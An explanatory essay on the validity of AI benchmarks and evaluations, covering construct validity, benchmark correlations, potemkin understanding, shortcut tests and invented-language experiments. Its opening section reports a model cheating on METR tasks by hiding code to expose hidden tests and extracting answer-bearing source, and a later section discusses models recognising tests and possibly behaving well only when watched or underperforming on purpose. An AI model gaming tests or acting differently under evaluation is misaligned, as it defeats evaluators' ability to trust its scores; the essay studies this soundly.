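Even when the questions are sound, evaluators have to decide what counts as solving them. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, found in June that this decision could change a result more than twentyfold. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon.

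The model in question, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The same set of attempts gives three very different results:

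| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

METR's usual rule makes sense for estimating how long a task someone can hand over and expect to be done honestly. It may underestimate ability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it properly. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids this problem but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The interval then extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

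METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used the general trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change its conclusions.

The refund shop has to make a similar choice on a smaller scale. If the agent pays the right refund without verifying the customer's identity, a grader that checks only the payment will count a success. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the shop should test the agent with the instructions it will have at work. (The harness can change an honest score too, as it did on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3.)

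### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability might behave well only during tests, or might deliberately score badly on them. It might also misbehave more in a test because it has inferred that its actions have no real consequences.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in 12 models using 746 records of AI conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Li and colleagues summarized the results with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen record of real use, with ties counting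 as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's series did best.

The two sets of records also differed in other ways. Agent sessions made up 44% of the real-use records but 24% of the test records. A model that called every agent session real and every chat a test would have scored about 0.60, so this difference may have helped but doesn't explain the results by itself. Every judging model also rated one Claude model's sessions as more like real use than other models' sessions. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this effect, which can otherwise change the judging models' ranking.

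The models were asked directly whether they were being tested, so the results show how well they recognize a test when asked, not whether they consider the possibility unprompted or act on it. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings on both questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that it might be in a test in up to a third of the runs in which evaluators looked for scheming. During the training of its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80%. When several research groups altered the internal activity associated with this awareness, the models' safety-related behaviour changed.

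This is good evidence that recognizing a test can affect a system's behaviour, but nobody can yet say how much it changes a particular score. The problem is probably worse for tests of honesty or restraint than for tests of skill. A system that knows it is being tested can still show that it can do algebra, but its honesty during the test is little evidence of how it behaves at other times.

### Three accounts of a valid test

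A score can be sound even when the test measures the wrong thing. Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they study attributes such as reasoning ability that, unlike height, can't be measured directly. They call these attributes constructs. Freiesleben compares three accounts of what makes a test of a construct valid.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to things we can observe, a web they called a nomological network. For example, a theory may predict that people who reason well also tend to have good working memory (the ability to keep information in mind while using it), but may have high or low emotional intelligence. A reasoning test is valid to the extent that its scores fit these predictions. Convergent validity means that scores on tests of the same or related abilities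 rise and fall together, while discriminant validity means that scores on tests of different abilities do so less, or not at all.

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane argued that validity depends on how people interpret and use a test's scores, not on the test alone. On their account, evaluators have to set out the steps from a score to an interpretation or a decision and provide evidence for each step. A maths test might therefore be valid for deciding which pupils need extra lessons but not for deciding whom to hire.

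Denny Borsboom's 2004 account of test validity is the simplest and most demanding. It requires that the attribute being measured exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. A thermometer easily meets this standard because heat makes the liquid in it expand.

Freiesleben argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best at present. Borsboom's account would require evidence that reasoning exists as an attribute inside a model, which research on models' internals has not yet found. A follower of Borsboom could conclude that nobody can measure a model's reasoning, but we would then lose a useful way to describe and predict what models do. Or he could say that the ability is just a pattern of behaviour. That removes causation from the account, since doing well on one kind of task doesn't cause a model to do well on another.

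Messick and Kane's account avoids these questions about what exists, but Freiesleben complains that it does little to help work out what reasoning is. Kane himself accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually require a network. Researchers still disagree about what "reasoning" means in a language model, and Freiesleben thinks they should settle that before they argue about uses.

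In practice, researchers would draw up the network before writing any questions. Freiesleben would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of human mental abilities. It treats reasoning as a combination of narrower tasks such as continuing a number sequence, solving a logical syllogism and planning several steps ahead. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task and check that independent benchmarks of the same task agree. They would then use a weighted average of the results as a reasoning score and compare it with scores for working memory and other abilities across many models.

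Borsboom has objected that few psychological terms, if any, can be identified by their relations alone, and that no correlation is large enough to establish validity. Freiesleben replies that psychologists had to use simple networks because people will take only a limited number of tests, whereas a model can take hundreds. He grants that a good fit between theory and scores doesn't prove a common cause. But we should find a good fit if there is a common cause, and he thinks the fit partly justifies words like "reasoning" even if there isn't one.

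When the scores don't fit the theory, either the theory or the benchmark could be at fault. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because AI researchers have little experience validating benchmarks. That is sensible for now, but researchers who always blame the benchmark will never find out if the theory is wrong. The theory describes people, and Freiesleben accepts that reasoning may relate to other abilities differently in a model. He still prefers to start with how these abilities relate in people, because that keeps the word "reasoning" close to what users will take it to mean.

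The refund shop's managers can mostly avoid this dispute. They can observe the agent handling refunds, so they can follow Messick and Kane and defend each step from the score to their decision. They would need something like a network only if they wanted to claim that the agent reasons well in general.

### Whether benchmarks of different abilities measure different things

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tried convergent and discriminant checks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what each was meant to measure. After dropping eight benchmarks with unusable or unreliable rankings, they compared how the rest ranked the models. If reasoning and knowledge are different abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark, but often they did not.

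Answers to individual questions gave a similar result. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues hid some of the models' answers and tried to predict them, first by assuming one ability behind both benchmarks and then by assuming a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Assuming separate abilities improved accuracy by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" named distinct abilities, assuming separate abilities should have improved accuracy more for the mixed pairs.

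The method can detect a real difference. Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, and the improvement was 0.062 for pairs containing one benchmark of each kind.

Desai and colleagues also found that a benchmark's format was a better predictor of which other benchmarks its results would agree with than the ability it was supposed to test. Benchmarks that used a language model to grade answers tended to rank models similarly, even when the benchmarks covered different subjects. Their scores may therefore partly measure how well a model's style of answering suits the grader.

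The BBQ benchmark, designed to test for social bias, seems to be mislabeled. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons poorly. BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues note that BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, so a company could improve its published bias score by making the model reason better.

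The finding about reasoning and knowledge is less conclusive. People's scores on most mental tests also rise together, and psychologists usually describe this pattern with a single general factor. Desai and colleagues didn't remove such a factor before comparing the benchmarks, and a strong one could hide smaller differences between abilities.

### Separating ability from size

Larger language models, trained with more computing power, do better at almost everything, so scale is an obvious possible explanation for a general factor in their scores. A general factor in people's scores has no such obvious explanation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, proposes a statistical model that takes scale into account.

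Psychologists usually begin with a latent factor model, which Kearns writes as

$$x = Lf + e.$$

Here x is the list of a model's benchmark scores, f is a shorter list of abilities that nobody observes directly, and L records how strongly each ability affects each benchmark. The last term, e, covers errors, such as those caused by a badly worded question. If two maths benchmarks measure mathematical ability, that ability should have a large weight in L for both and a smaller one for a history quiz.

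When applied to language models, this method tends to find one dominant factor. Kearns describes a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac in which a single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. In a smaller study by Burnell and colleagues, the leading factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Kearns concludes that such factors are largely proxies for model size. Computer scientists use a different method to predict benchmark results from the computing power used in training, but Kearns objects that it ignores errors in the benchmarks.

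The thesis combines the two. Size influences a model's abilities, and those abilities influence its scores, with some error. Kearns fitted this version to results from a public leaderboard of open models and reports that the dominant factor disappeared. The combined version also fit better than the latent factor model on measures that penalize complexity, and predicted scores on benchmarks outside the original set more accurately than the computer scientists' method.

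This suggests that language models may have distinguishable abilities that raw correlations between benchmarks obscure. But the statistics can't establish that a factor labeled "reasoning" measures reasoning. Kearns also warns that published models are not a random sample, since companies may release only those that did well in private testing. The method also requires each model's size, which the developers of leading commercial models seldom disclose.

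### A review of 445 benchmarks

Most benchmark authors do much less to support their claims. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences, covering most of the conferences from 2018 or 2020 through 2024. They narrowed these to 2,189 papers with a keyword search, then to 522 with a language model. Next, 29 experts read the remaining papers, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

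About 78% of the papers in the review defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of these definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53.4% gave any evidence or argument that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at the conferences it covered.

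Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark authors should define the ability they want to measure and keep unrelated skills out of the score. If a test requires answers in a complicated format, for example, they should check separately whether the model can produce that format. The questions should be representative of the task. Questions from AIME, a maths competition that bans calculators, use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so they don't show how well a model handles large numbers. Authors who reuse old questions should explain the drawbacks, and all authors should prepare for contamination, report uncertainty and study the errors that models make. They should also justify each step that links the ability to the score.

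The review shows that readers often have to construct a benchmark's validity argument themselves. Branford and Kraft take it as support for their view that many benchmarks are "largely useless", but this goes too far, because a paper without a validity argument may still describe a good test.

### A validity argument for GSM8K

Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Suppose a developer reports a score of 95% on it and claims that its model can reason logically. Messick and Kane would have us examine each step from the score to that claim.

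The score first has to reflect whether the answers are correct. Annotators checked the problems before release, and each has a short answer that a program can compare with the model's. Some errors may be slips in arithmetic, though, which the benchmark isn't meant to test. Its creators gave their own model a calculator, but other evaluators may not, so two published scores may not be comparable. Bean and colleagues would prefer that the model write out the calculation and the scoring program work out the result.

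The next step is to infer that a model that does well on these problems will do well on others like them. The set is large, and the annotators worked from varied starting points, which is good evidence that it covers grade-school word problems well. But scores fall on newly written problems, which suggests that some models have benefited from contamination. A developer could strengthen this inference fairly easily by reporting results on new problems and on reworded versions of the old ones.

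It is harder to infer mathematical reasoning from success on word problems. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", which introduced GSM8K, attributes the benchmark's difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but it doesn't measure the two separately or analyse the errors. If most failures came from misreading the question, GSM8K would largely be a reading test. Correlations between benchmarks help a little. In Burnell and colleagues' study, GSM8K shared a factor with MATH, another set of maths problems, as it should. But BBQ, a bias benchmark, belonged to the same factor, and the study covered only 29 models, with a factor model that fitted the data poorly by the usual standards.

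GSM8K provides almost no evidence for the last step, from mathematics to logical reasoning in general. Its problems need only basic arithmetic, and none of them asks the model to find the flaw in a legal argument or work out who must be lying. Bean and colleagues consider the benchmark generally valid for grade-school maths. The developer could defend a claim about grade-school maths by testing the model on new problems, but it would need different tests to support the broader claim it announced.

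### Whether rankings survive

Benchmarks have nevertheless helped researchers build much better systems. Hardt calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine, and he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. They may have succeeded because researchers mostly used them to choose between methods, which only requires the scores to be in the right order. The best-known evidence is Recht and colleagues' ImageNet replication, in which the model that scored best on the old pictures also scored best on the new ones.

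A little algebra shows when to expect this. Let $a_i$ be model i's true rate of success and $s_i$ its score. If a flaw distorts every model's score in the same way, then $s_i = g(a_i)$ for some increasing function g, and the order stays the same. Contamination can affect each model differently, so that $s_i = a_i + c_i$, where $c_i$ is what model i gains from having seen the items. A worse model 1 then overtakes a better model 2 whenever

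$$c_1 - c_2 > a_2 - a_1.$$

A model with a true rate of 70% that gains 12 points from contamination would score 82% and rank above an uncontaminated model with a true rate of 75%.

The defence therefore holds only for flaws that leave the ranking of models unchanged. A SWE-bench test that no correct fix can pass lowers every model's score by the same amount. But a test that requires a function name the task doesn't mention favours models exposed to the original fix. Cheating can also change the ranking. Transformer reports that under METR's usual rule, which doesn't count cheating as success, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. If METR did count it, GPT-5.6 Sol might well come out ahead of both, depending on how much their scores also rose.

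Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those of HELM, an earlier project that ran some of the same benchmarks but showed each model a few worked examples first. On ten benchmarks, the average correlation between the two sets of rankings was 0.74. On four others, where models wrote free answers that had to match the key exactly, it was only 0.25, probably because models without examples formatted their answers differently. The comparison covered just three models, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that a change in prompting alone can reorder models on some benchmarks.

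Even a stable ranking orders models only by what the benchmark measures. If accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ mostly reflects reasoning, a company that wants its least biased model could get the same winner every time it runs the test and still choose the wrong one.

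## Testing understanding with questions the benchmark did not ask

People may disagree about whether a high-scoring model understands a subject, even when the benchmark has a sound answer key and measures what it is named for. They can make some progress by asking other questions that should be easy for anyone who understands the subject and hard for a system that relies on something narrower. Researchers have asked models to use concepts the models had just defined, changed the wording or numbers of problems the models could solve, disturbed situations the models had learned to predict, and tested models on invented languages they could not have seen.

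### When a few exam questions are enough

Mancoridis and colleagues set out when a handful of questions can show that someone understands a concept. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the pieces of text relevant to the concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function f that gives 1 to each piece of text it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be all the interpretations that people might hold, most of them mistaken, and $\mathcal{F}_l$ all those that a language model might hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of items for which

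$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{and}\ f(x) = f^*(x)\ \text{for all}\ x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*.$$

In words, a person who gets every item in S right must have the correct interpretation, because no human misunderstanding fits those answers.

A haiku can be defined simply as a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only three ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, some accept any three lines, and some accept any three lines totalling 17 syllables. An examiner shows them two short poems about a frog and asks whether each is a haiku.

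| Interpretation | Poem with 5, 8 and 5 syllables | Poem with 6, 6 and 5 syllables |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (5-7-5) | No | No |
| 5-8-5 | Yes | No |
| Any three lines | Yes | Yes |
| Any three lines with 17 syllables | No | Yes |

Only someone with the correct interpretation answers no to both poems, so together they form a keystone set. Neither poem would be enough alone, because for each one, a mistaken interpretation also leads to the right answer.

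A model given the same poems might apply the correct rule to poems about nature but accept any three lines about office work as a haiku. No person misunderstands haiku this way, so the examiner had no reason to test for it. The model would answer both questions correctly and then accept three rambling lines about a broken printer. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, whose façades had nothing behind them. A potemkin is an error about a concept by a model that answered that concept's keystone questions correctly, such as accepting the printer poem.

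Keystone questions are therefore a valid test for models if $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$, though it is enough that every misunderstanding a model can have is one that people can also have. Whether or not this holds, the score still predicts performance on further exam questions, by the hold-out principle. But people usually care about other uses of the concept, and the exam is evidence about those only if the model has no potemkins.

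### Defining a concept and then using it

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone, because they trust that a person who can clearly define a haiku knows what one is. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) and 11 psychological biases. Seven models from 2024 or early 2025 defined each concept, and 94.2% of the 224 definitions were correct.

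The models then had to use each concept to classify examples as true instances or not, generate examples that met extra conditions, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It then seemed to recognize that the two words don't rhyme.

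The potemkin rate is the share of a model's answers that are wrong, counting only concepts it defined correctly. Guessing gets half of the classification questions right, so the paper doubles the share for that task, which gives a model that only guesses a rate of 1.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | About 27% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
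| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

Doubling the error rate makes sense because if a model can answer some questions correctly and tosses a coin for the others, it gets half of the others wrong, so twice its error rate is the share of questions on which it guessed. But a reader who compares 0.55 with 0.40 may think the models made the most mistakes in classification, when they made the fewest there. The version that Mancoridis and colleagues published in the conference proceedings gives the overall classification rate as 0.44. This is probably a mistake, because both versions list the same rates for the seven models, and those rates average 0.55.

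A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers and offers a table of raw errors. But it halves all three columns, when the paper had doubled only the classification rates, so its figure of 20% for generating and editing should be 40%.

The post makes a better objection when it points out that students memorize definitions they can't apply, and that some people can give good examples of a concept they can't define. The study didn't measure how common this is, because people labelled the examples and judged the models' answers but didn't take the test. Mancoridis and colleagues rely instead on examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. The missing comparison matters because if people who can define a concept also fail to use it, a definition isn't a keystone even for people, and the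 models' failures aren't potemkins by the paper's definition. The post's author guesses that people would do better than the models, which seems likely for rhymes and haiku, but that would have to be measured.

Errors on some of the other tasks seem less likely to show a lack of understanding. Averaged over the seven models, 71% of the games they wrote were wrong, compared with 16% of their examples of psychological biases. But when classifying examples, they got about 21% wrong for game theory and 35% for the biases. If the models understood game theory less well than psychology, they should have done worse on game theory in both tasks. The demands of each task may explain more. One prompt asked for a three-by-three game with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, those in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, and could also forbid repeating any number. A student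 who understands Pareto optimality could easily get that wrong at the first attempt. For the biases, models had to judge whether the writers of Reddit posts showed, say, naive cynicism, and their answers were marked against the majority view of three psychologists. The figures for games are also rough, since each model wrote only one game per concept.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the worry that one definition is too little to count as a keystone. In a simulation, they added several correct classifications to the keystone set, then counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten further questions correctly. The larger set helped only modestly. But ten correct answers is a demanding standard, since a model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would meet it only $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the time.

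Another of their tests needs no human comparison. Nine models wrote examples and non-examples of each concept, and in a separate query each model judged whether its own text was an example. When the two answers conflict, at least one must be wrong. On a scale where 1 is as bad as guessing, the models averaged 0.22, meaning they contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 0.03. DeepSeek's V3 scored 0.13, and its reasoning model R1 scored 0.04. This fault was much rarer in some models even when the paper appeared, so the paper's averages shouldn't be read as estimates for current models.

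The paper also describes an automatic method that works for ordinary exam subjects. When a model correctly answers a question from MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, the model writes five more about the same concept, answers them and grades the answers. It also writes and grades subtly wrong answers, which shows whether it simply approves everything. In one case, a Claude model correctly identified people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people, where one's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather, correctly answered "third cousins", and marked that answer wrong. Across the nine models the rate was 0.62, or about 31% before doubling.

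Mancoridis and colleagues call 0.62 a lower bound, because a model may also grade a wrong answer as correct. That bound assumes that every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept. A slip in counting generations or a failure to notice a very subtle planted error would also count as a disagreement, so the true rate of misunderstanding might be lower.

Later work has found a similar gap in another subject, though not on every test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models identify what characters in stories know or believe with how well they use this to answer further questions. On SimpleToM, a test with questions about the characters' behaviour, a Llama model identified the mental states 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the applied questions correctly. The gap was at least 21 percentage points for every model. On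 another test, OpenToM, it was never more than 8.5 points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better on the questions meant to be more demanding. So how much a correct definition or description reveals about a model's ability to use the idea seems to depend heavily on the test.

### Changing the wording and the numbers

A shortcut is a cue that lets a system answer test questions correctly without the ability the test's designers wanted to measure. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2020) collected examples in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Image classifiers could recognize cows in fields but not on beaches, because they relied on the grass. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did much worse at hospitals outside its training data, because it had learned to tell hospitals apart, partly by a metal marker on the scans. More test items from the same fields and hospitals wouldn't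 reveal the problem, because they contain the same cues. Geirhos and colleagues recommended testing on cases where the cue no longer predicts the right answer.

Text provides shortcuts too. The Winograd Schema Challenge asks what a pronoun refers to in pairs of sentences that differ by one word. In one pair, a tree has fallen through a roof, and the owner has to get "it" removed in one sentence and repaired in the other. The task's designers hoped that only common sense would give the right answer. But Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* explains that a language model will have encountered many more examples of people repairing roofs than of people repairing trees, so it can choose the roof from that association alone. This is less clearly cheating than using the hospital marker, since knowing that people repair roofs is part of common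 sense.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested how much changing the names and numbers in GSM8K maths problems affects models' scores. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Many models scored lower than on the originals, and their scores varied between versions even though the required reasoning was the same. The best models lost little, with GPT-4o staying at about 95%.

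Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On problems with such remarks, GPT-4o got about 63% right, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got about 77%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were reproducing steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

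The kiwi problems support this conclusion only in part. Nearly every number in a school exercise matters, so a pupil may reasonably assume the five small kiwis are there for a purpose. Around 1980, French researchers told schoolchildren that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. Most of the children calculated an answer. They could do arithmetic and were following a habit that usually works in class. Scores may also fall on problems with new numbers because the sums are harder, which would be a weakness in calculation rather than in reasoning.

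These figures are for models from 2024. Models have since moved on to much harder mathematics, and o1-preview's smaller loss suggests that longer reasoning helps them ignore irrelevant remarks. But skill at hard problems doesn't by itself show that a model is no longer easily distracted, so the test is still worth running, and it is easy to run. The refund shop could take 50 requests that its agent handles correctly and add to each a remark that is irrelevant under the policy, such as that the parcel arrived on the customer's birthday. If none of the 50 decisions changes, the shop can be about 95% confident that such remarks change fewer than 6% of decisions. That would be good evidence that the agent doesn't depend on the exact wording of a request. The agent could still be relying on a cue that the added remarks leave unchanged, such as the price of the item.

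### Closing roads and asking about forces

Some experiments change the situation a problem describes, rather than just its wording, to test whether a system has learned how the situation works or only what usually happens in it. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks like those in language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, without giving them a map. The networks gave legal turns almost every time, so they would have scored nearly full marks on a benchmark of other ordinary trips.

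Vafa and colleagues tested whether the networks had learned the street plan by comparing routes that end at the same junction. A driver has the same options from there whichever route they took, so a network that has learned the map should allow the same turns after either route. The networks often allowed different turns. When the researchers reconstructed the map that a network's routes implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them physically impossible. The networks also performed badly when they had to take detours. Vafa told MIT News that closing just 1% of the streets reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

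Networks trained on random routes through the city did better than those trained on sensible trips, perhaps because they had seen more of the odd positions a detour can lead to. Similarly, a network trained on random legal Othello games did much better on the tests than one trained on championship games. Li and colleagues showed that a network can learn the state of an Othello board from lists of moves, but how completely it learns this seems to depend on how varied the games are.

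In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group of colleagues asked a similar question about orbits. Kepler could predict where the planets would be from the shapes of their paths. Newton explained those paths with a law of force,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also explains tides and falling apples. The researchers trained a network on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets instead, which should have been easy for a network that was already using Newton's law. It did poorly. The formula that best fitted its predictions looked nothing like Newton's, and it changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems.

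A network can predict positions without calculating forces, as Kepler's laws do, so this failure doesn't show that it learned nothing general. It does show that almost perfect prediction is weak evidence that a system has learned the underlying law. The networks in these experiments were also trained for a single task, unlike a commercial language model trained on many explanations of Newton's law. Such a model can state the law, but researchers would still have to test whether the model uses it.

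For the refund shop, changing the policy is the equivalent of closing a road. If the shop cuts the period for returns from 30 days to 14, an agent that applies the policy should refuse claims made between day 15 and day 30 and treat the others as before. An agent that has instead learned which claims the shop usually pays may keep paying some of the late ones. Before changing its policy, the shop can run this test by giving a copy of the agent the new policy and a set of old requests.

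### Following instructions for an invented language

A model may have seen reworded problems and even detours in its training text, but it is much less likely to have seen a language that someone has just made up. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) used invented languages to test a strong version of the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by their statistics without any grasp of meaning. In this version, shallow patterns, such as which symbols tend to follow or occur near which others, can explain everything a language model does.

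The researchers described rules for odd languages in plain English, without examples, and chose rules that a model would get wrong if it relied on familiar patterns of text. They ran each rule 50 times on GPT-4o, on Qwen with and without a written reasoning stage, on OLMo, and on a version of Llama trained only to predict text. To check whether the test material might have appeared in training data, they searched eight large training collections for 19 distinctive strings from the prompts and answers. Only one turned up, in unrelated contexts.

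One experiment used letter pairs that are rare in English. The models wrote an ordinary English story, then an English story after a prompt that listed the rare pairs, and finally a story in a new language built from those pairs. If models just repeat what is in the prompt, the last two stories should contain the rare pairs about equally often. For GPT-4o, the median share of rare pairs was 0% in the ordinary story, 0.2% in the English story after the list, and 57% in the new-language story. OLMo and Qwen showed much the same pattern. Llama didn't clearly use the pairs more when asked to write in the new language than when the prompt only listed them.

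In another experiment, models had to add an irrelevant verb to each verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When they were also told that the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, every model chose less similar verbs. The change was modest, but it is hard to explain by which words usually occur together, because the models were instructed to go against that pattern.

The translation tasks were the hardest. In one, the models had to apply about 15 rules at once to translate between two invented systems. The ending "-qw" marked the past tense in one system and the future in the other, so copying it gave the wrong tense. Qwen with its reasoning stage sometimes matched an answer key exactly. A still harder task had about 17 rules and required answers in digits and punctuation marks, none of which appeared in the prompt. On a scale where 1 is an exact match with the key, the median score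 was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for both OLMo and Llama.

Block's machine, which looks up stored answers, would fail these tests, since nobody could have stored the answers in advance. A model that passes must be using the content of the instructions in some way. Zimmerman and colleagues call this meaning-mediated abstraction. They don't claim that it amounts to reasoning or human-like understanding, and they accept that one could still call it pattern matching if patterns can be abstract enough. So the results refute the strong version of the parrot claim but not every version. Bender and Koller could reply that a model can translate a sentence about a cat between two invented systems without connecting either version to cats. The weakest results came from Llama, the model closest to pure text prediction, so later training may explain part of the other models' success.

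Zimmerman and colleagues also use their results to criticize benchmarks. OLMo had scored 87.6% on GSM8K and 85.6% on IFEval, which tests instruction following, but failed the hardest translation completely. They think the most likely explanation is that some benchmarks lack construct validity. The results don't prove this, because a valid test of simple instructions can still be weak evidence of whether a model can follow 17 rules at once, which many people would also get wrong. The criticism is stronger against anyone who treats 85.6% on IFEval as evidence of a general ability to follow instructions. For decisions about using a model, Zimmerman and colleagues recommend tests designed for the particular setting, and they don't propose their own languages as a new benchmark.

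### Lacking an ability or failing to show it

A model that fails one of these tests may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but not show it under the test's conditions. Linguists and psychologists have long made this distinction about people. In 1965, Noam Chomsky called the ability "competence" and its use "performance", but "competence" can also mean doing a task well, so "underlying ability" is clearer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether a child knows that someone else can believe something untrue. A child may fail because she doesn't understand the wording of the question, and a language model may fail because of the required answer format.

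Chaz Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to machines in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*. He argued that a comparison is fair only if people and machines work under similar constraints. For instance, image classifiers confidently label some images as particular objects when people see only meaningless static. A classifier has to choose one of its labels and can't reply that the picture is static, so this difference alone doesn't show that it sees images differently from people. When experimenters made people choose from the classifier's labels too, people picked the classifier's answer more often than chance would predict.

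Test conditions can also favour people. *Agentic Large Language Models* observes that human participants may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks while models get only the question. A later Apple study reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on long puzzles. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* reports a related complaint from researchers, who replied that people also do badly on such puzzles, especially without pen and paper.

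Some models have information that they don't show when asked. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) discusses base models, which have been trained only to predict text. A researcher can tell which sentences are grammatical from the probabilities a base model assigns to their words, yet base models seem unable to answer the same question when asked directly. An examiner who relied on direct questions would wrongly conclude that the models had learned nothing about grammar.

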